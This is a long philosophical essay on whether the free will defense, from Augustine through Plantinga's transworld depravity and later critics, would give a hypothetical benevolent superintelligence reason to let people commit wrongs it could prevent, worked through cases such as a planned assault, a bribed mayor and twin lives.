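# The free will defense as a reason for a superintelligence to let humans choose wrongly

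## The question and the terms it needs

The free will defense is a response to the problem of evil, which is the difficulty of believing in an all-powerful and perfectly good God when the world contains so much wrongdoing. It holds that God lets people do wrong because their freedom to choose is worth the resulting harm. Philosophers have worked on the argument for some sixteen centuries, nearly always with God as the one who permits wrongdoing. But the reasoning applies to any agent that could stop people from doing wrong and must decide whether to. A superintelligence, a hypothetical artificial agent whose knowledge and power far exceed those of any human, would be in that position.

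Suppose a man plans to attack his former business partner because he believes she cheated him. He has learned that she locks up the office alone on Thursdays, and he has told nobody. A superintelligence infers the plan from his purchases, searches and movements. It could warn her, call the police or keep his car from starting. What reason could it have to do none of these things?

The case supposes that the superintelligence is benevolent, foresees most wrongs, and can prevent them with negligible effort and risk to itself. No existing AI system has these powers. These assumptions rule out the ordinary excuses of people who fail to stop a crime: that they did not know, could not have helped, or would have put themselves in danger. Any remaining reason must be a reason for letting the attack happen, and must motivate an agent that cares about the woman. Philosophers of religion have long looked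 for such a reason, since God as they conceive him has no excuses either. Lewis (1993), in *Evil for freedom's sake?*, writes that on Christian teaching God had ample warning of every evil deed, could have prevented it or stopped it midway, and in many cases did not rescue the victims afterwards, which makes him an accessory before, during and after the fact. Lewis was an atheist, but he hoped the free will reply would have some success, because he did not want a proof that all the Christians he knew were muddled or worshipped a devil.

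### Where the free will reply comes from

The reply goes back to Augustine, in *De libero arbitrio*, a dialogue written between 388 and 395. His companion Evodius asks why God gave people free choice, since without it they could not sin. Augustine answers that nobody can live rightly without willing to, so people needed free will to live rightly. He adds that punishment and reward would be unjust if people did not act by their own will. Evodius replies that nobody can live wrongly by means of justice. If God gave free will for the sake of right conduct, he asks, why did he give it in a form that people can misuse?

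Mackie (1955) made a similar objection more rigorously in *Evil and Omnipotence*, arguing that believers contradict themselves by holding that God is omnipotent, that God is wholly good, and that evil exists. To derive the contradiction, Mackie added two principles: a good thing always eliminates evil as far as it can, and there are no limits to what an omnipotent thing can do. If both are true, a good and omnipotent being would leave no evil.

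Mackie called the free will reply perhaps the most important of the proposed solutions, but he rejected it. He argued that if a person can freely choose the good once, it is logically possible for that person to freely choose it every time, so God could have made people who always do. He also asked why God should not leave people free to will rightly but intervene when he sees them beginning to will wrongly. A believer could answer that even a wrong free choice has value that outweighs its wrongness, but Mackie thought this flatly contradicted what believers say about sin elsewhere.

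These two objections do not apply equally well to a superintelligence. It did not make the man who is planning the attack, so nobody can fault it for how he turned out. *The Problem of Evil and Modern Philosophy I* divides the free will reply into two claims, that it is better for the world to contain people with free will and that it is better to let them exercise it. A superintelligence can use only the second, because people existed before it did. Mackie's question about stepping in applies to it directly. So does his principle that a good thing eliminates evil as far as it can, because stopping one man takes far less than omnipotence.

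Believers mostly answered Mackie by defending the reply he had dismissed, the free will defense. It is the most widely discussed response, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Problem of Evil*. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga published its best-known version in the 1970s. In 2012 the philosopher Brian Leftow wrote, in a passage that opens *Logical Arguments from Evil and Free Will Defences*, that purely logical arguments from evil were widely conceded to be dead.

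### Defense and theodicy

Plantinga called his argument a defense, by which he meant an argument that God and evil could both exist. A defense need not give God's actual reason for permitting evil. A theodicy gives a reason, offered as true or likely, that would justify permitting evil. Mackie had alleged that God's existence contradicts the existence of evil, so a defense was enough to answer him. It needs only one consistent story in which God has a good reason to permit evil, even if the story is far-fetched.

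Lewis showed how low this standard is by inventing a defense of his own. Perhaps people are wrong about which things are good, malice, despair and torture are among the best things in life, and God permits cruelty to hand out some of these goods. Nobody believes this, including Lewis, but a defense does not have to be believable. He thought the interesting work lay between a mere defense and a claim to know God's reason, in hypotheses about that reason that are at least somewhat plausible.

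A superintelligence needs more than a logically possible reason for letting humans choose wrongly. It has to decide what to do, and showing that its conduct could be consistent with goodness under some hypothesis doesn't give it a basis for that decision.

### Two accounts of free choice

The value of freedom depends on what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about that. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. Libertarian free will (no relation to the political doctrine) is the power to choose between options when nothing before the choice, inside or outside the agent, settles which one the agent will take. On this account, the man's anger may push him towards the attack but cannot guarantee that he will choose it. Compatibilism is the view that a choice can be free even if earlier causes determined it. Lewis, himself a compatibilist,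 counts a choice as free to the extent that it shows the chooser's own beliefs, desires and character and was not produced by causes that bypass them. On his view, a man who attacks out of resentment acts freely even if his history made both the resentment and the attack inevitable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives two main arguments against compatibilism. One is that a free agent must be able to do otherwise, and nobody in a determined world can. The other is that a free agent must be the ultimate source of the act, but in a determined world sufficient causes of the act existed before the agent was born. Some compatibilists reply that people can do otherwise even if determinism is true, and others that freedom doesn't require this ability. Lewis thought the best argument for compatibilism was that people know better that they are sometimes free than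 that their acts are ever undetermined. Maden's *Compatibilism* (2024) reports that most philosophers working today are compatibilists.

This majority is awkward for the free will reply. If compatibilism is true, God could have arranged the causes so that everyone's own character always led them to do right, without making anyone less free. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could make small adjustments over many years so that the man never comes to want to hurt anyone. So the reply works only if the libertarian account is true and libertarian freedom is worth much more than the compatibilist kind. Lewis rightly insists that the dispute over their worth is about value and can't be settled by changing the vocabulary.

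The reply also applies only to moral evil, which comes about through the wrongful use of the will, as in the planned attack. An earthquake is natural evil, which comes from natural causes alone, so respect for free choice gives a superintelligence no reason to let it happen. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Providence* counts as moral evil a good deal of the poverty and disease that greed, hatred or laziness helped to cause, so a superintelligence that held back for freedom's sake might have to hold back from much more than preventing crime.

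### The freedom argument

Removing the theology from the free will defense leaves the freedom argument, which is that the value of free and responsible choice justifies an agent in permitting wrongs it could prevent. The argument has four premises.

1. Free choice between right and wrong has great value.
2. It has that value only if people make some wrong choices and those choices take effect.
3. The value outweighs the harm that results.
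4. The agent that permits the harm has the right to accept it on the victims' behalf.

*Divine Providence* gives two reasons why free choice is valuable. Free creatures choose their own principles to live by, and in this they resemble their creator. God also wants people to love him spontaneously, since forced affection is a poor substitute. A superintelligence could borrow the idea that it is good for people to choose their own principles, but it could hardly appeal to a desire for their love.

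The premise that some wrong choices must occur is strictly too strong, because people with libertarian freedom might never misuse it. Lewis claims only that leaving people free implies allowing them to do evil, which makes it unsurprising, though not inevitable, that evil follows. The difference matters less for an agent with foresight. The superintelligence already expects the man to attack, so if it leaves him free to do so, it accepts the attack.

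The man's free choice may completely explain the attack, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies* distinguishes a causal explanation of an evil from a justification for allowing it. Someone still has to show that leaving him free was a great enough good to make up for her injuries. The British philosopher Richard Swinburne has tried to justify God's allowing such harm by appealing to the value of being responsible for what happens to other people.

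The most easily overlooked premise is the right to accept harm for somebody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a morally sufficient reason for permitting pain with a mother who lets a doctor give her baby a polio injection. The baby who feels the needle also gets the protection, and the mother is entitled to decide for her. On Thursday, the woman would be injured for the sake of the man's freedom. Some theists, including Eleonore Stump, accept a "victim-centered constraint," on which God may permit suffering only if it is good for the one who suffers. Others reject it. A theist, unlike a superintelligence, can add that God made the victim and can compensate her after death, although the philosopher Stephen Maitzen objects that compensating someone does not justify what happened to her.

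### Three points at which to step in

Choosing to do wrong is separate from succeeding at it. *Divine Providence* further distinguishes between forming an intention, trying to carry it out, and the harm that follows if the attempt succeeds. A superintelligence that foresees an attack could therefore intervene at any of these three stages, and would deprive the attacker of something different at each.

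The superintelligence could act before he has formed the will to attack, while he is still brooding. An audit of the old accounts might show him that his partner never cheated him. That would give him a reason not to attack but leave the choice with him, so even a libertarian could not object. Or the superintelligence could act on his brain so that the idea never takes hold. That would determine his choice and destroy the good that the freedom argument is meant to protect. Mackie's suggestion that God step in when people begin to will wrongly concerns this same stage, and whether it takes away anyone's freedom depends on how God does it.

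The superintelligence could also wait until he has decided and then keep the car from starting. In a similar example in *Theodicies*, God makes a man on his way to commit a rape twist his ankle and fall. That man has chosen as freely as anyone does, and his choice is as wicked as it would have been had he arrived. In *On the Free Choice of the Will*, Augustine judged that a man who wants to sleep with another's wife, and lacks only the opportunity, is no less guilty than one caught in the act. So if freedom of will, the ability to choose or intend something, is what has value, stopping the car takes none of it away. Anyone who wants the superintelligence to leave the car alone must also value freedom of action, the ability to carry out one's choice and bring about its effects.

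The last opportunity to intervene comes between the act and the harm. The man reaches the office and swings, and something turns the blow aside. He has chosen and acted, but she is not injured. *Divine Providence* grants that God could in principle do this every time, but holds that freedom would be a sham if an evil will could never have its way. The same passage places the sin in the willing and not in its consequences. If so, it is hard to see why the consequences have to follow for the freedom to be real. The objection also applies only to an agent that blocks every wrong, so a superintelligence could accept it and still turn aside this one blow.

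## The bribed mayor: what Plantinga's free will defense proves

In *God, Freedom, and Evil*, Plantinga (1974) illustrates the best-known version of the free will defense with a story about a bribed mayor. Curley Smith, a mayor of Boston, opposes a new freeway because its route would destroy the Old North Church. L. B. Smedes, the director of highways, offers him $35,000 to drop his opposition, and Curley accepts. Smedes then lies awake wondering whether Curley would have accepted $20,000.

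Plantinga's proof works only if Smedes's question has an answer that God does not choose. If Curley would have taken $20,000, not even an omnipotent being can arrange that offer, leave him free, and have him refuse.

### How to show that two claims are consistent

Mackie argued that a good being eliminates evil as far as it can. Plantinga replies that a good person may not know that a friend has run out of gas on a freezing road, and that a climber who finds two men stranded ahead of a storm may have time to save only one. An omniscient and omnipotent being has neither excuse, so Plantinga grants, for the sake of argument, that such a being, if good, eliminates every evil it can properly eliminate. To eliminate an evil properly is to do so without destroying a good that outweighs it or causing something worse. This principle contradicts the existence of evil only if it is a necessary truth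 that an omnipotent being can properly eliminate every evil. Plantinga denies this, because a good that outweighs an evil may require that evil, as bearing pain magnificently requires being in pain.

Faulting Mackie's premises doesn't show that God and evil are consistent, since another critic might find better ones. Plantinga therefore uses a standard method for showing that two claims are consistent, which is to find a third claim that could be true together with the first and that, together with the first, entails the second. In his example, a behaviorist who thinks that thinking is nothing but movement of the larynx sees a contradiction between "Jones did not move his larynx after April 30" and "Jones did some thinking during May." But Jones might have had an operation on his larynx on April 30 and spent May writing a paper on Kant. That story is compatible with the first claim and entails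 the second.

The problem of evil starts from the claims that God is omniscient, omnipotent and wholly good, and that evil exists. To show that both can be true, Plantinga adds a third claim, which only has to be possible in the very wide sense in which it is possible that Henry Kissinger has swum the Atlantic. The third claim is that God created a world containing moral good and could not have done so without creating one that also contained moral evil.

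### Worlds that God cannot create

Plantinga's argument for this possibility begins by defining freedom in the libertarian sense. An action is morally significant for someone if it would be wrong to do it and right to refrain, or the reverse. Keeping a promise usually qualifies, while having Cheerios for breakfast instead of Wheaties usually does not. People have significant freedom when they are free with respect to a morally significant action.

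Plantinga's next premise is that a world whose creatures are significantly free, and freely do more good than evil, is more valuable than a world with no free creatures, other things being equal. God can create free creatures but cannot cause them to do only what is right, because then they would not be doing it freely. Compatibilists reject this last step. Some hold that people act freely if they would have acted differently had they chosen to, even if earlier causes fixed their choice. Plantinga replies only that one might as well say that jail doesn't limit a prisoner's freedom, since he could come and go if he weren't in jail.

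Mackie objected that God could have made people who always freely choose the good. Plantinga restates the objection in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could have been, specified so completely that it settles every question. In some possible worlds, people are significantly free and never do wrong. If an omnipotent God could make any possible world actual, he could have chosen one of those. The German philosopher Leibniz also thought God could create any possible world, and concluded that ours must be the best of them. Mackie concluded from the wrongdoing in our world that there is no such God. Plantinga thinks both were wrong to assume that an omnipotent God could create any possible world, and he calls this mistake "Leibniz's Lapse."

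Let S be the whole situation in which Smedes offers Curley $20,000. It includes Curley's character, his finances and his freedom to take the money or refuse it, but not his decision. Suppose that if S were actual, Curley would accept. Because he is free, there is a possible world in which S is actual and he refuses. To create that world, God would have to bring about S and leave the decision to Curley. But then Curley would accept, and God would have created a different world. If God instead made him refuse, Curley would not be free, so S would not be actual.

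If Curley would have refused the $20,000, then by the same reasoning God could not have created the world in which he accepts. Either way, there is a possible world that God cannot create, and which one it is depends partly on Curley. Philosophers call statements about what people would freely do in a given situation counterfactuals of freedom. Molinism, named after the sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis de Molina, is the view that such statements are true or false independently of God's will, and that God knows which are true and uses that knowledge in deciding what to create.

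### Transworld depravity

Curley's decision about one bribe puts only some worlds out of God's reach. For the defense to succeed, it has to be possible that God could not create any world with moral good and no moral evil. Plantinga therefore defines a condition he calls transworld depravity. A person suffers from it if, for every possible world in which that person is significantly free and does only what is right, there is some action and some situation such that:

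1. in the situation, the action is morally significant for the person;
2. in the situation, the person is free to do it or not;
3. the situation is everything in that world except the person's decision about the action and whatever would settle it;
4. if the situation were actual, the person would go wrong.

The fourth condition has to hold in the actual world, because in the faultless world the person does right. If God tried to create that faultless world, the person would do something wrong. Transworld depravity doesn't require unusual wickedness, since one wrong act is enough.

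Even if everyone who has ever lived suffers from transworld depravity, God could still have created other people. To cover people who never existed, Plantinga applies the condition to essences. An essence is a set of properties that one person has in every world where that person exists, and that nobody else could have. When God creates a person, he gives an essence an actual bearer. An essence suffers from transworld depravity if its bearer would go wrong in the way just described.

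The proof then runs as follows.

1. It is possible that every created person's essence suffers from transworld depravity.
2. If every one does, then whichever people God creates, they will do something wrong if they are significantly free.
3. So it is possible that God could not create a world with moral good and no moral evil.
4. This possibility is compatible with God's being omniscient, omnipotent and wholly good, and with his having created a world that contains moral good.
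5. Together, these claims entail that evil exists, so God's existence is consistent with evil.

Plantinga does not say that anyone actually suffers from transworld depravity, and an essence that does suffer from it could have been free of it. Da Silva (2024), in *Are Plantinga's theodicy and defense incompatible?*, uses this point against the objection that Plantinga's defense would make Jesus a sinner if Jesus has a created essence.

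Plantinga extends the method to the amount of evil. It is possible that every world with as much moral good as ours and less moral evil contains someone who would have gone wrong if God had tried to create that world. He also extends the method to natural evil, such as earthquakes. Augustine attributed much natural evil to Satan and other fallen angels, but Plantinga's defense requires only the possibility that free spirits cause it.

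### Whether universal depravity is possible

The proof convinced many philosophers, including William Rowe, a prominent atheist. But Plantinga gave little support for the premise that everyone could suffer from transworld depravity. Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne (1998), in *Transworld sanctity and Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, grant all of his assumptions about freedom, value and possible worlds, but ask why anyone should believe this premise.

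Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne define a condition opposite to transworld depravity. An essence has transworld sanctity if its bearer would go right at every choice in every faultless world that God tried to create. Plantinga's hypothesis is that every essence suffers from transworld depravity, and their rival hypothesis is that, necessarily, some essence or other has transworld sanctity. If the rival is possibly true, it is true in every possible world, because what is necessary doesn't vary from one world to another. It would then be true in a world where every essence suffers from transworld depravity, so some essence there would have both conditions, which is a contradiction. At most one of the two hypotheses is therefore possible, and they find no better reason to think Plantinga's is possible than to think the rival is.

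They compare Plantinga's premise to a claim about the decimals of pi. A mathematician might have no argument either way but find it compelling that the string 7777 might never occur in them. Her conviction is no evidence, because the decimals of pi could not have been different. A friend suggested to them that if one essence could be depraved, and two could, then all could. They replied that one can imagine one world in which Bill and Jane never marry, and then a second, without learning that there is no world in which the couple marries.

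Howard-Snyder and O'Leary-Hawthorne also suggest repairing the defense by claiming only that nothing we reasonably believe rules out universal depravity, rather than that it is possible. Anyone who says that God and evil contradict each other would have to rule it out, and nobody has. This is enough to answer Mackie, but it doesn't prove that God and evil are consistent.

Otte (2009), in *Transworld Depravity and Unobtainable Worlds*, raised a more damaging objection to the version in *The Nature of Necessity*, Plantinga's more rigorous book of the same year. Its fourth condition for transworld depravity was that the person would have gone wrong if God had brought about everything God brings about in the faultless world. Suppose Adam makes only one free choice, whether to kill himself. He decides not to, and God then announces that Adam has chosen well and makes him ruler of Eden. If God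 had done everything he does in this world, including making the announcement, Adam could not have chosen wrongly. So Adam cannot suffer from transworld depravity, and universal depravity is impossible.

Otte considered counting only what God does up to the time of the choice. But a God who foresees free choices could make his announcement to the angels before the choice. Leaving out everything that depends on the future solves this problem but not another. If Adam would kill himself before fathering Abel, Abel would never exist and so would never do wrong. Otte therefore asks what each person would do if the world had reached the point at which that person chooses. This comes close to the definition in *God, Freedom, and Evil*, which already requires the situation to include the person and leave the choice open.

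Otte then noticed that a person with transworld depravity would go wrong at the first free choice. If that choice were good, God could end the world right after it and so create a world with moral good and no moral evil. Otte therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis that serves the same purpose. It says that whenever God tries to create a faultless world, at least one person would go wrong. If Zac would choose wrongly before Zeb has any choice to make, God cannot create the faultless world even if Zeb would always do right. Otte admits that he has not shown this hypothesis to be logically possible either, only that we cannot rule it out. According to the philosophy of religion blogger exapologist (2009), Plantinga agreed with Otte's points.

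Pruss (2012), in *A counterexample to Plantinga's Free Will Defense*, argues that universal depravity is impossible on Otte's revised definitions too. In his example, Eve must either eat an apple or dance a jig, and this is the only free choice that anyone ever makes. She wants to obey God, though not overwhelmingly, and has no desire to disobey. If she would dance if God forbade the apple, he can forbid the apple. If she would eat the apple despite the ban, she would surely eat it if he forbade the jig instead, so he can forbid the jig. Either way, God can create a world in which someone is significantly free and nobody does wrong. Pruss extends the example to any number of people by giving each a separate prohibition.

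The argument depends on the principle that someone who would choose an option would still choose it if the reasons for it were no weaker and the reasons against it no stronger. Pruss took the idea from Plantinga himself, who argued that if Curley accepted $35,000, he would surely have accepted $36,000. Libertarians who discussed the principle with Pruss tended to deny it, pointing out that someone whose memory of a choice was wiped might choose differently if the same situation came up again. Pruss agrees, but sees no good argument that gets from this to denying his principle. He thinks that even critics who reject it will find it hard to resist a weaker version, under which God could probably create a faultless world.

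Other philosophers have tried to do without universal depravity. *A simpler free will defence* (2015) replies to Otte and Pruss with a simpler and more plausible defense. Pruss suspects that the problem is Molinism, not free will defenses in general.

### Whether there are facts about what people would freely do

Adams (1985), in *Plantinga on the Problem of Evil*, wrote that Plantinga had argued convincingly for the consistency of God and evil, but Adams has long opposed Molinism. According to Pruss, Adams thinks nearly all counterfactuals of freedom are false. He makes an exception for the $36,000 bribe, because Curley actually took $35,000, which makes it true that he would have taken more. But a smaller bribe gives Curley less reason to accept, so his actual choice doesn't settle Smedes's question of whether he would have taken $20,000. It may be false that he would have taken it and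 also false that he would have refused it.

Otte explains that Plantinga assumed there are true counterfactuals of freedom as a concession to his opponents. A critic who says that God should have acted differently, so that nobody did wrong, relies on a claim about what people would then have done, and can hardly state the objection without such truths. Otte also gives a version of the defense that does not need them. God could not have guaranteed a faultless world if it is false that the people in it would have freely chosen rightly had God brought the world to the point of their first choice. This can be false because they would have chosen wrongly, or because there was no fact about what they would have chosen.

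### What a superintelligence could take from the proof

Suppose a superintelligence learns that Smedes is about to offer Curley the $35,000. It could expose the plan, freeze the payment or leave both men alone. Plantinga's proof gives it hardly any reason to leave them alone, because he argues only that universal depravity is possible.

Even if universal depravity were true, it wouldn't bear on this decision. The condition concerns worlds in which a person never does wrong, and by the time a superintelligence exists, nearly everybody has already done wrong, so it can't bring about those worlds. Even if Curley was bound to do wrong at some point, it doesn't follow that he has to do wrong now, and he seems capable of refusing $2. If there are facts about which offers he would freely refuse, a superintelligence could use them to ensure that he gets only those offers, much as God chooses which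 prohibition to give Eve. Curley would still be free when he turned the money down, though Smedes would be less free to offer it.

Plantinga writes that God cannot give creatures the freedom to perform evil and at the same time prevent them from performing it, but his argument supports this only when God prevents the evil by determining the choice. A superintelligence that stopped the payment after Curley had accepted the bribe would not have determined his choice.

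The claim about the amount of evil is more useful. Plantinga says it is possible that any attempt to create a world with as much good as ours and less evil would have failed because someone would have gone wrong. A superintelligence might find that stopping one bribe would provoke a worse crime. That would be a good reason to hold back, but only because holding back prevents the worse crime, not because Curley's freedom is valuable.

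Plantinga's proof only assumes the value of freedom, in a premise that compares a world of significantly free people with a world that has no free creatures. God faces that choice before he creates anyone. A superintelligence that stops a bribe still leaves a world full of free people, so it would need to know how much value is lost when one person is prevented from doing one wrong act.

### Freedom without the chance to do wrong

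Cohen (2025), in *The opposition of omnibenevolence towards evil*, accepts Plantinga's libertarianism, Molinism and transworld depravity, and challenges only his premise about value. Cohen calls a free action morally innocent if the person had alternatives, but none that would have been wrong or obligatory. Choosing Cheerios over Wheaties is usually an example. If free actions are valuable because they make us the authors of our lives, Cohen argues, then innocent ones must be valuable too, since they also involve the ability to do otherwise. God could therefore have had the value of freedom without any evil by creating people who make only innocent choices.

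One reply is that significant freedom may be worth more than innocent freedom. But if freely doing one's duty were twice as valuable as a similar innocent act, God could have created twice as many people with innocent freedom and lost nothing. The reply works only if no number of innocent choices, even infinitely many, could match the value of one free act of duty. Cohen doubts this, although he grants that a world of innocent choices would be radically different from ours. It might need different laws of nature or people with different minds, and it might resemble the heaven Augustine described, where nobody can do wrong.

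Cohen also objects to the rule that a good being only has to remove the evils it can properly eliminate. On Plantinga's definition, God cannot properly eliminate Paul's minor scrape if it is part of a larger good made up of the scrape and somebody else's delirious happiness. Yet God could heal the scrape and leave the happiness alone. Cohen thinks a good being should remove any evil if doing so causes no equal or greater evil and does not lower the total value of the world, even if some good is lost and has to be made up elsewhere.

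A superintelligence could not start again with people who have only innocent choices, and replacing the people who exist would be a far worse wrong than a bribe. But it could give existing people many more innocent choices. Someone it freed from poverty could choose among more kinds of work, places to live and ways to spend the day. If it also stopped corrupt officials from selling their decisions, people would lose some significant freedom and gain a great deal of innocent freedom. On Cohen's view, that exchange could leave the world no worse for freedom and better for the people corruption harms. This is consistent with Plantinga's premise, which is only that significant freedom is better than no freedom at all.

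## A free life and its determined twin: what libertarian free will is worth

Freya and Dora live in different worlds, but their lives are alike in every deed, thought and feeling. At twenty-six, each empties the savings account of an aunt who had trusted her with the password, and the aunt spends two winters in a house she can't afford to heat. Each is ashamed and pays most of the money back. Years later, each nurses her husband through a long illness. The only difference is that Freya has libertarian free will, so nothing before her choices settled what she would choose, while Dora's world is deterministic, so earlier causes fixed everything she did.

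The freedom argument requires Freya to have something that Dora lacks, and a third life shows how much it has to be worth. Another Dora is also determined, but her temperament and upbringing led her never to touch the account. Her world is better than the thieving Dora's by the harm the theft caused, while Freya's is better than the thieving Dora's by the value of libertarian free will. Freya's world is therefore better than the honest Dora's only if libertarian free will is valuable enough to outweigh the aunt's two cold winters and the damage to Freya's conscience. This comparison is rough because it assumes that freedom is worth the same whatever a person does with it.

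### What Freya has that Dora lacks

In *God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will* (2021), the American philosopher Laura Ekstrom considered whether free will is valuable in itself, and then six things that people say it makes possible: love, moral responsibility, a meaningful life, a sense of self, genuinely good actions and creativity. Byerly (2023), in a review of the book titled *Laura W. Ekstrom. God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will*, reports that Ekstrom found only two of the six, moral responsibility and a true sense of self, likely to need libertarian freedom.

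Surprisingly, love does not seem to require libertarian free will. The theologian John Hick held that God cannot guarantee the most valuable kind of loving response from people, because a response with that value can't have been determined. This is plausible if we picture someone under hypnosis, but Dora was not hypnotised. She came to love her husband as Freya did, by living with him and learning what he was like, and neither husband has any reason to feel cheated. Ekstrom gives the example of parents who could not do otherwise than love their children, and their love is no less genuine for that.

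The sense of self makes a small difference. If it means feeling, while hesitating over the aunt's password, that both options are still open, then Freya is right and Dora is mistaken. Dora could correct the mistake by becoming a determinist, but she would then no longer be Freya's exact twin.

This leaves responsibility. On the libertarian account, Freya can deserve blame for the theft and credit for the nursing because both began with her. Dora deserves neither, even if it is natural to thank her, because her acts go back to conditions before her birth. In another review, *Laura Ekstrom, God, Suffering, and the Value of Free Will*, Hendricks gives the example of Sally, who sacrifices her life to save Karen. He thinks it better if Sally does this freely, but says he doesn't know how much better. Byerly suggests two further goods that Ekstrom left out. One is that people's decisions make a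 difference to the world in a way they could not if determinism were true. The other is that God trusts people, making himself vulnerable to their decisions, and some of them prove worthy of that trust.

Derk Pereboom argued in *Living Without Free Will* (2001) that we probably lack the freedom that deserving blame requires, and that we could live well without it. People would still deliberate, love one another and think some acts wrong. Instead of resenting a wrong, they would feel sorrow and resolve to prevent the next one. A state could detain dangerous people for the same reason it quarantines carriers of a disease, who don't deserve confinement either. Pereboom also doubts that indeterminism alone would give Freya more control than Dora. If Freya's greed and scruples made the theft likely without settling it, then nothing about her settled it. He thinks a person who directly caused her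 own choices, without anything causing her to do so, would have enough control to deserve blame, but he sees no good evidence that people are like that.

### Whether it could pay for the harm

Suppose Freya does deserve her blame and her thanks, and Dora doesn't. Ekstrom still thinks such goods aren't worth the suffering that comes with them, because "the cost is simply too high." She imagines God telling someone that they are about to feel the greatest pain a human being can feel so that people can have libertarian free choice. She doesn't think anyone would be reassured. Swinburne could not believe that parents would deny their children free will if the decision were theirs. Ekstrom answers that she would deny it to hers, because of the harm they might do with it and the guilt they would carry afterwards.

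She also writes that if someone came after her children meaning to hurt them, his free will would count for nothing in her decision about what to do. This example is the closest to the situation of a superintelligence, which has to decide whether to rescue people. It doesn't show that the attacker's free will has no value, because a mother fighting him off would also give no thought to his other plans, and those have some value. But it does show that any value his freedom has is much too small to justify delaying a rescue.

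Ekstrom also argues that if free will were valuable in itself, a harmful act done freely would be better overall than the same act done without free will. Most people think the reverse, and would judge Freya more harshly than a niece who emptied the account under hypnosis. Hendricks replies that the act can be worse because a free agent did it, while the situation is better because it contains a free agent. This is consistent, but it places the value in Freya's being free rather than in her stealing freely, and she would still be free if the bank froze the transfer. Hendricks's defense of the value of free will therefore gives a superintelligence no reason to let the theft go through.

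In *The Free-Will Defence*, Kenneth Einar Himma (2009) doubts even that much. He finds no support in common moral intuitions for the claim that a world with free beings is morally better, other things being equal, than a world without them. This matters because the problem of evil gets its force from those intuitions, so a theodicy they don't support will not weaken it. The twins make his doubt easy to share. We admire Freya for her kindness to her husband, but Dora was just as kind. Dora's conduct lacks nothing that Freya's has, so the conduct free will leads to can't be the reason to value it.

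A libertarian can answer that Dora is impossible. Rooney (2025), in *Of Distributive Justice and Hellfire*, holds that a fully deterministic agent's acts at best resemble intentional ones. If so, Dora never nursed anybody, and libertarian free will is worth as much as having people in the world. A drawback of this answer is that it makes the existence of people depend on whether the laws of nature happen to be deterministic.

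### A discovery in physics

Fischer objects to this dependence in *Free Will and Theism* (2016). On the libertarian view, he writes, our status as responsible agents "hangs on a thread," because it depends on whether the laws of nature carry probabilities of 100 percent or only of 95 or 99. Suppose Freya had a 99 percent chance of staying with her sick husband and Dora had a 100 percent chance. A libertarian need not say that a one percent chance of doing otherwise is enough for freedom, but must say that there is no freedom without some such chance. It seems curious to Fischer that so much should depend on this difference.

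The libertarian Peter van Inwagen rests his case against compatibilism on the principle that if I have no power over one fact, and no power over its leading to a second, then I have no power over the second. Fischer's example is Wilson, who mows his lawn on a Wednesday. If determinism is true, the state of the world on Monday and the laws of nature together guarantee the mowing. By Wednesday morning Wilson has no power over Monday or the laws, so by the principle he cannot refrain from mowing. But van Inwagen says that if physicists convinced him that determinism is true, he would give up the principle and go on believing that people are free and responsible.

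Fischer calls this "metaphysical flip-flopping." He argues that learning about the laws of nature gives us no evidence about a principle concerning power, so if van Inwagen would have a good reason to reject the principle after learning that determinism is true, he has the same reason now. Van Inwagen might answer that determinism would prove that one of his views was mistaken, but Fischer replies that the mistaken view could as easily be the belief that we are free. If van Inwagen learned that he lived in Dora's world, he would conclude that Dora was responsible after all, which would remove the main thing that was supposed to set Freya above her.

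If a superintelligence let thefts happen out of respect for libertarian freedom, its reason for doing so would depend on physics in the same way. A proof that the laws are deterministic would remove that reason, though nothing about thieves or their victims would have changed. Without such a proof, it would still have to discount the value of that freedom by the chance that nobody has it, while the harm to the aunt is certain.

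### Rooney's reply: free will need not outweigh anything

Rooney thinks it is a mistake to weigh free will against harm. He calls free will a "moral transformer," something that changes how it is right to treat people. A patient's consent, for example, turns a surgeon's cut from an assault into a treatment, and nobody explains this by saying that the consent is valuable enough to outweigh the wound. Similarly, people who choose freely can deserve the character they form and its consequences.

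He uses this to defend the doctrine of hell. Following Thomas Aquinas, he takes hell to be essentially persisting forever in bad desires, and he argues that if people don't want union with God, God does not harm them by letting them not want it. As Rooney reads it, Ekstrom's objection assumes that God may allow a setback to someone's welfare only if it is necessary for that person's welfare. He rejects this principle because people have a dignity that nobody can weigh against other goods, and respecting that dignity means attending to what they themselves want. He thinks God could have allowed Judas to sin for a good purpose, to give him the chance to repent and become a great apostle, as Peter did. The chance had a point even though Judas wasted it.

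This is a fair answer to Freya if she complains that nobody stopped her from becoming a thief, but it doesn't answer the aunt. Consent changes what may be done to the person who consents, and Freya's choice changes what Freya deserves. The aunt chose nothing and did nothing to deserve harm, so her claim to protection is unchanged. For people in her position, Rooney draws on a different part of Aquinas. God may take away a good man's external goods, as he did Job's, because these are good only insofar as they serve virtue, and God knows when losing them will help. A superintelligence could let the aunt freeze on that ground only if it knew that the cold would make her more virtuous, and believed that her comfort mattered only insofar as it served her virtue.

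Hendricks mentions a possibility that Ekstrom doesn't discuss, that God might have a duty to give people free will even if its value does not outweigh the harm. For a superintelligence, the corresponding duty would be not to take anyone's free will away, and freezing the transfer would not breach that duty.

### The blessed in heaven

Christians who use the freedom argument have traditionally also held that the blessed in heaven cannot sin, and that no human life is better than theirs. Hoque explains in *Enhanced Agency Theodicy* that if the supreme good is a life with no freedom to choose between good and evil, it is hard to see how that freedom could be valuable enough to justify a world with moral evil. Yujin Nagasawa, Graham Oppy and Nick Trakakis pressed this problem in 2004. A similar problem arises about God, who Rooney says has free will in circumstances where sin is impossible. The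 philosopher Thomas Talbott calls God the freest of all beings and human freedom a pale reflection of his. If Rooney and Talbott are both right, the best freedom doesn't include the power to do wrong.

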